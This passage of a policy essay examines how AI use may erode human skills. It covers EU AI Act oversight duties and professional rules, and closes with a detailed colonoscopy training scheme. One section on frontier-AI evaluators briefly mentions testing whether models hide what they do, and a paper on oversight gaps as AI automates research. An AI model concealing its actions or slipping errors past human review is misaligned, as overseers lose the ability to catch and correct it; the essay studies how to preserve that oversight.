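The Act distinguishes the provider, usually the company that develops an AI system, from the deployer, the organization that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the law's current text, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

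A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers under the AI Act. A deployer must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support." It must also follow the provider's instructions, suspend the system if it may be dangerous, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell workers before using the system at their workplace. The EU revised the Act in July 2026 but left the sentence about competence unchanged, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms.

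None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. That law took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. One difficulty with the original date was that the official guidance and technical standards were not ready, according to Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high-risk AI systems* (2026).

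The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The 2028 date is the last in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and it will normally apply to colonoscopy software because regulated products include medical devices. The Act largely exempts systems already on the market before these dates unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities have a later deadline. Some hospitals could therefore use older software for years before the duties applied.

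Providers and deployers already have a weaker duty concerning their staff's "AI literacy," which means understanding AI's opportunities and risks well enough to use it sensibly. Until July they had to try to ensure a sufficient level of it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that they now only have to support its development and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. AI literacy also doesn't ensure that people can work without AI, since a doctor could know a great deal about AI and still have lost the ability to find a polyp unaided.

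### Competent overseers, but from where?

Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how overseers should maintain their competence when AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could cope if an automated component were unavailable. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes "Who is qualified to perform this oversight?" among the basic questions that still need answers.

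Gaube and colleagues also describe several possible goals of oversight, which require different abilities. In colonoscopy, a doctor might take over when the software stops working, notice a polyp it failed to mark, or work with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. Taking over requires her to find polyps by herself, while working well with the software also requires her to know when to ignore a false alarm. A hospital could send its doctors on a course about the software's known weaknesses and fairly claim to have trained them as overseers, but the course would be little help if the software crashed and they had to find polyps by themselves.

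Article 26 increases the demand for competent people without requiring anyone to train more of them, which is the larger omission for a profession as a whole. In Ostrom's terms, it covers appropriation but not provision. If the duty makes experienced doctors more valuable, more juniors may want to train, but they will still need a hospital to offer them a post.

Regulators have some room to fill this gap. A hospital's overseers need to remain competent for as long as it uses the system, so official guidance could reasonably recommend periodic tests without the software. Article 26 also preserves deployers' other duties under national law, which should allow a health ministry or licensing body to require unaided practice. However, it preserves deployers' freedom to organize their own staff, and a hospital might cite this against a detailed quota of such practice.

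### What professional bodies have adopted

Few professional rules deal directly with deskilling. The clearest binding ones are the American practice requirements for airline pilots and reactor operators, which predate modern AI. Both jobs had a powerful regulator, and accidents in either could kill many people at once. Even in aviation, flying by hand on ordinary flights is recommended but not required.

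Accountants have a different kind of rule, which is binding wherever a regulator or national body has adopted it. Their international ethics code lists automation bias among the influences that can distort judgement, and requires accountants who intend to rely on a technology's output to determine whether doing so is appropriate. However, the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates British auditors, reported in 2025 that the largest firms were not formally measuring how their automated tools affected audit quality.

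The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy warned about deskilling years before the Polish colonoscopy study. Its 2019 guideline on imaging suggested that doctors might use detection software if good clinical studies supported it, and named deskilling and over-reliance among the significant risks. The society classed this advice as a weak recommendation based on low-quality evidence.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) is also advisory, though it interprets professional rules that most states have adopted in some form. Under the opinion, lawyers should verify what generative AI produces, to a degree that depends on the tool and the task, and managers should train their staff in using AI. Software engineers rarely need a licence. Members of the Association for Computing Machinery should keep up their professional competence under its code of ethics, but the code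 doesn't bind programmers who haven't joined.

None of these documents on accounting, endoscopy, law or software sets a minimum amount of unaided work. They mostly address whether a professional checks the machine's output, and they assume that she knows how.

### Lovett's preference for credentials and subsidies

Lovett proposes action at three levels, all as hypotheses to test. Employers could introduce AI only after juniors had passed certain stages of training, require a minimum period of independent work, or set aside places where juniors practise without AI. They could also use AI that asks people questions instead of giving them explanations. In an experiment by Danry and colleagues that Lovett cites, the questions helped people judge whether an argument was logical, though only within the same session.

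Professional associations are the second level. Lovett wants different associations to try different combinations of Ostrom's principles, observe the results and copy what works. Governments are the third level, and he would rather they invest than prohibit. He suggests subsidies and tax credits for employers that preserve training, grants for associations that experiment, and voluntary credentials for people who demonstrate skill without AI. People without the credential could still work. He does not think new regulatory requirements should come first, but he allows that regulators could extend existing rules in safety-critical fields and that continuing education might include compulsory tests without AI.

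A voluntary credential is a good first step because it keeps nobody out of a profession, which makes it much harder to abuse than a licence. It is also easy to withdraw if the skill turns out to be useless, which matters because nobody knows how long human checking will remain valuable.

But a credential does little to make employers train people, and could even discourage them. In Acemoglu and Pischke's theory, employers can afford to train workers partly because rivals can't tell how good those workers are. A credential gives rivals that information. It benefits the junior, who may accept lower pay while she earns it, but makes it easier for another hospital to poach her. We can't expect patients to press hospitals to train juniors either, since few patients choose their radiologist. The chemical industry's experience with Responsible Care suggests that a voluntary programme without outside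 checks may improve its members' reputations but little else.

Subsidies address the employer's incentive more directly, but they also pay for training that would have happened anyway. In the first example of ten hospitals, a hospital came out 0.7 units ahead by cutting a junior post, so a subsidy slightly above that would persuade it to keep the post. Suppose the region has 100 such posts and hospitals would otherwise cut 20 of them. If the government can't tell which 20, it must subsidize all 100, at a cost of about 70 units, or 3.5 for each post it saves. The money for the other 80 goes to hospitals, but the government could have spent it on something else. A fund that charges every hospital and pays those that train would avoid most of this cost to the government, but it would have to be compulsory.

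Lovett's approach therefore fits occupations such as software engineering, where there is no licence to attach a duty to and there is little evidence. It fits hospitals less well, because a regulator already oversees them and patients could die from a missed diagnosis.

### The people who evaluate frontier AI

The same problem exists among the people who evaluate the most advanced AI systems. They might test whether a new model can help someone attack a computer network, whether it hides what it is doing, or whether its developer's safety measures work. Few people can do this well, and AI is starting to do some of the research work they learned from.

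*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap in AI research as the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight it gets. According to the paper, automated researchers could widen this gap by producing more experiments and code than people can review. Companies might also employ fewer human researchers, and those who remained could lose the close knowledge of their systems needed to find errors.

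Automation could also narrow the gap. AI leaves detailed logs, can help with checking and may free researchers from routine work. Chan and colleagues note that companies might use the freed time to make AI more capable rather than oversee it, and that a company with enough capable people can still skip oversight to save money. They recommend that companies track how many researchers they have, how those researchers spend their time and how often AI-introduced errors get past human review. Reviewing how well past oversight worked would take the most effort of these measures but come closest to testing skill.

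Demand for outside evaluators is rising. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of AI developers, and California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors. Developers have also pledged to host embedded evaluators, who work inside the company but come from outside it.

Embedding evaluators at AI developers could greatly increase demand for them. Suppose six developers each release four major models a year, and five outside evaluators each spend six weeks on every model. That is 720 weeks of work, or about 16 full-time evaluators. If each developer also hosts five evaluators all year, the total rises to about 46. These invented numbers are tiny compared with the number of radiologists, but the number of qualified evaluators is also tiny.

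This work has no licence or standard apprenticeship. People mostly learn it inside AI developers, university laboratories, government institutes and a few non-profits. The developers probably give the best training, because they have the newest models, and they can usually pay the most. A radiologist who moves to a neighbouring hospital still serves the same region, but an evaluator who leaves a non-profit for a developer keeps her skill and stops being an independent check on that company. Hiring alone can therefore shrink the pool of independent evaluators, so limits on recruitment make more sense here than in radiology. One such limit is a waiting period before an auditor may join a company she audited.

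Official documents already allow for a shortage of qualified evaluators. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) commit to outside evaluation of their riskiest models, but can proceed without it if an early search finds no adequately qualified evaluators. This exception is reasonable, since a bad evaluation may be worse than none, but it also means that developers have lighter obligations if nobody trains evaluators.

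A public registry such as California's could set standards for evaluators through its conditions for entry, but it would only list existing evaluators. Developers could set the standards instead, since they know the most about the work, but they also have the clearest conflict of interest. The evaluators could form a professional body, though most of its members would depend on a handful of developers for access and income. The nuclear industry's mix of permanent inspectors, staff on loan from companies and a regulator in the background is probably the best model, but AI developers compete much harder than power companies did, so each would worry about letting a rival's staff see its unreleased models. A workable version might have developers pay into a common fund according to the computing power they use for training, with a public institute employing the evaluators and rotating trainees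 among them.

Required practice would also look different for evaluators. Unlike polyps, which will look much the same in 2030 as they do today, AI models may by then fail in new ways. Recent experience with the newest models may therefore matter more than many years in the field, and a test of unaided skill would need new questions for each generation of models. Evaluators will also need AI to help with the volume of work, so the unaided skill worth preserving is probably the ability to design a test and recognize when its result is wrong, not to write all the code by hand.

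### A design for colonoscopy

Colonoscopy is a better place to try commons rules in detail, because doctors can switch the detection software off and researchers already measure what doctors find without it. A hypothetical region has ten hospitals and 60 doctors who each perform 300 colonoscopies a year, or 18,000 in total. The hospitals and doctors form an association. Because the hospitals are members, it can bind the employers who decide when to use the software.

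| Design principle | The association's rule |
|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Every hospital that performs colonoscopies belongs, as do its doctors and trainees. The shared resource is their unaided skill and the senior doctors' time for teaching |
| 2. Local fit and proportionality | Doctors perform 5% of their colonoscopies unaided. Hospitals pay according to how many colonoscopies they perform, and those that train get money back |
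| 3. Collective choice | Hospitals and doctors vote separately, and a rule needs a majority of each. Patients' representatives sit on the council |
| 4. Monitoring | Software logs show which procedures were unaided, and doctors from other hospitals inspect a sample |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Penalties begin with a reminder to a doctor or a private letter to a hospital |
| 6. Quick conflict resolution | Three members from uninvolved hospitals and a patients' representative hear appeals within two weeks |
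| 7. Right to organize | The public health authority recognizes the association, but must approve its rules and can veto them |
| 8. Nested enterprises | Hospitals arrange the schedule, the region monitors and pays, and a national body sets the tests |

The separate votes keep hospitals from abolishing unaided work to save time and doctors from inflating it to protect their jobs. The health authority's approval further protects patients and reduces the risk under competition law. As in Valencia, nobody judges a dispute that involves their own institution.

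### What unaided practice costs patients

At 5%, each doctor performs 15 unaided colonoscopies a year and the region performs 900. The software selects them at random so that doctors can't pick easy cases. Patients may refuse, and those who agree may be less likely to have an adenoma found. In 21 trials that Cesare Hassan and colleagues combined in 2023, doctors found adenomas in about 44% of patients with detection software and 36% without it. At that difference, doctors would find adenomas in about 72 fewer of the region's 900 unaided patients each year than they would with the software. At the smaller difference that Budzyń and colleagues observed in Poland, between 25.3% and 22.4%, the number would be 26.

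Most adenomas never become cancer, so these figures exaggerate the harm. In a 2025 *BMJ* guideline, Farid Foroutan and colleagues drew on modelling in which the software prevented roughly one case of colorectal cancer per 1,000 people over ten years. On that estimate, a year of the region's unaided procedures might lead to about one additional cancer over the next decade. The software also leads to more follow-up colonoscopies, and they weakly recommended against using it routinely. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against it in its 2025 guideline. The harm from withholding the software is therefore as uncertain as its benefit.

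The association can avoid most of this drawback by delaying the display, much as radiologists can read a scan before they see the software's marks. The software runs throughout but hides its marks until the doctor has examined a section of the bowel and recorded her findings. If she missed something, she goes back. This takes a few extra minutes, but she learns immediately what she overlooked, which she would not learn with the software switched off. As with scans, some doctors might rush the first look, so the association should compare their first findings with those of doctors working without any backup, if it can do so ethically.

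A hospital may not be able to arrange this alone, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, which may not allow the marks to be hidden. But Article 14 allows providers to meet their own duty partly by building oversight measures into the system, so an association that buys software for ten hospitals could require a delayed display in the contract.

Even if the software has to be off completely, the practice might still benefit patients overall. Regular practice would offset the loss of 26 to 72 detections if it raised detection in the region's other 17,100 colonoscopies by 0.15 to 0.42 percentage points. That improvement is small, but whether practice would produce it is pure speculation, since no study has shown how 15 unaided procedures a year affect a doctor's skill.

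### How many procedures does it take to notice a decline?

Suppose the association wants to detect a fall in unaided detection as large as the one in Poland, from 28.4% to 22.4%. It wants an 80% chance of noticing the fall if it is real, and accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference when nothing has changed. For two periods of equal size, the number of procedures needed in each is approximately

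*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two detection rates. The bracket comes to 0.377 and the squared difference to 0.0036, which gives a little over 820. A slightly more exact version of the formula gives 825.

| Who is being measured | Unaided procedures a year | Time to reach 825 |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor | 15 | 55 years |
| One hospital | 90 | About nine years |
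| The region | 900 | About 11 months |

The region can therefore compare one year with another, but reliably measuring a six-point decline in one doctor's detection rate this way would take longer than her career. Even after four years and 60 procedures, a doctor whose true rate was 28.4% could easily record anything from 17% to 40%. Raising the unaided share to 20% would shorten the time needed to measure one doctor's decline to about 14 years, but it would also quadruple any harm to patients.

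Detecting a smaller decline takes many more procedures. A fall of three percentage points, from 28.4% to 25.4%, requires about 3,400 procedures in each period, nearly four years' worth for the region. Ten regions that pooled their results could detect a fall of about two points in a year, which is a strong practical argument for a national body. These calculations treat every procedure as independent, so the association will need more procedures if some doctors decline much more than others.

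A change in patients could also lower the detection rate, as it may have done in Poland, so the association would need to record each patient's age, sex and reason for referral. It would also need to keep its data for much longer than the six months that Article 26 requires for logs. If it compares each new year with the first, the chance of at least one apparently significant fall in ten years could be as high as 22% even if nobody's skill has changed, so it should respond to a bad year first by investigating.

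### Video clips and simulators

Testing doctors on recorded video would measure their skill faster and at no risk to patients. The national body could collect clips for which later examination established whether a polyp was present, and ask doctors to find the polyps without software. Every clip can contain a polyp or a convincing false alarm, so each one yields more information than an ordinary colonoscopy, where most patients have no adenoma. To detect a fall from 75% to 65% in the share of polyps that doctors spot, a hospital would need about 330 viewings of clips with polyps in each round, or 55 for each of its six doctors. It would also need some clips without polyps to catch doctors who flag everything. The clips stay equally difficult from year to year, as long as nobody memorizes them.

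Video clips test whether a doctor recognizes a polyp on the screen, but not how well she steers the camera. A doctor who hurries past folds in the bowel wall will miss polyps that never appear in the picture, yet she could still get a perfect score on the clips. A physical or computer simulator can test steering and let trainees repeat difficult cases. Gan and Gan argue that practice need not preserve every task through which people once learned, as long as tests show that the replacement works. For this association, that suggests using simulators for much of the teaching, clips for the annual test, and a small number of real unaided procedures to check that doctors who score well on the simulators and clips also perform colonoscopies well.

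If that check succeeded for several years, the association could reduce the 5%. If doctors did well on the clips but their real unaided detection fell, the association would have reason to suspect their attention or technique, and to examine how they worked before ordering more practice.

### Paying for training and penalizing neglect

Suppose the association spends $1 million a year, mostly on supervisors' time. Each hospital pays about $56 for every colonoscopy it performs, with or without software, so a hospital that performs 1,800 pays $100,000. The association distributes the money to hospitals in proportion to the number of trainees they supervise. If the region has 12 trainees, a hospital with two of them receives about $167,000, which is $67,000 more than it paid, before its own training costs. A hospital that performs as many colonoscopies but has no trainees pays $100,000 and receives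 nothing. To keep hospitals from signing up trainees and ignoring them, the association pays part of the money only after the trainee passes a test without software.

The association cannot fairly penalize a doctor for a low detection rate on 15 patients, because the sample is too small, but it can tell from the logs with little doubt whether she did her 15 procedures. If she missed them by choice, a colleague reminds her. If she does so for a second year, she has supervised sessions, and after a third she may not work with the software until she has caught up. If she does very poorly on the clips, she gets a longer assessment and practice, not a penalty.

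If several doctors at the same hospital fall short, the fault is probably in the schedule, so the association deals with the hospital. It first sends a private letter, then adds a surcharge to the hospital's contribution, then publishes the failure. The surcharge can be modest because, with a delayed display that adds five minutes to a procedure, a hospital that skips all 90 of its unaided cases saves only seven and a half hours a year. If the hospital still refuses, the health authority could pay it less for each colonoscopy. This is better than closing the unit, which would mostly hurt people on the waiting list.

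Either a doctor or a hospital can appeal, and the most common dispute will probably be about which of them was responsible. A doctor who shows that her hospital never scheduled the unaided procedures receives no penalty, and the panel passes the case to the council as a complaint against the hospital. Members can appeal the panel's decisions to the health authority, and then to the courts.

The weakest part of the design is the requirement that doctors perform 5% of their colonoscopies unaided. This gives the region enough procedures to measure detection, but nobody knows whether it gives each doctor enough practice. The association could find out by randomly assigning half of its doctors to perform 5% unaided and the other half 20%, using the delayed display to protect patients. After two years, the groups would have performed about 900 and 3,600 unaided procedures. If the 20% group's detection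 rate was no higher than the 5% group's, after adjusting for each doctor's starting rate, the association would have little reason to ask for more unaided procedures than it needs for measurement.
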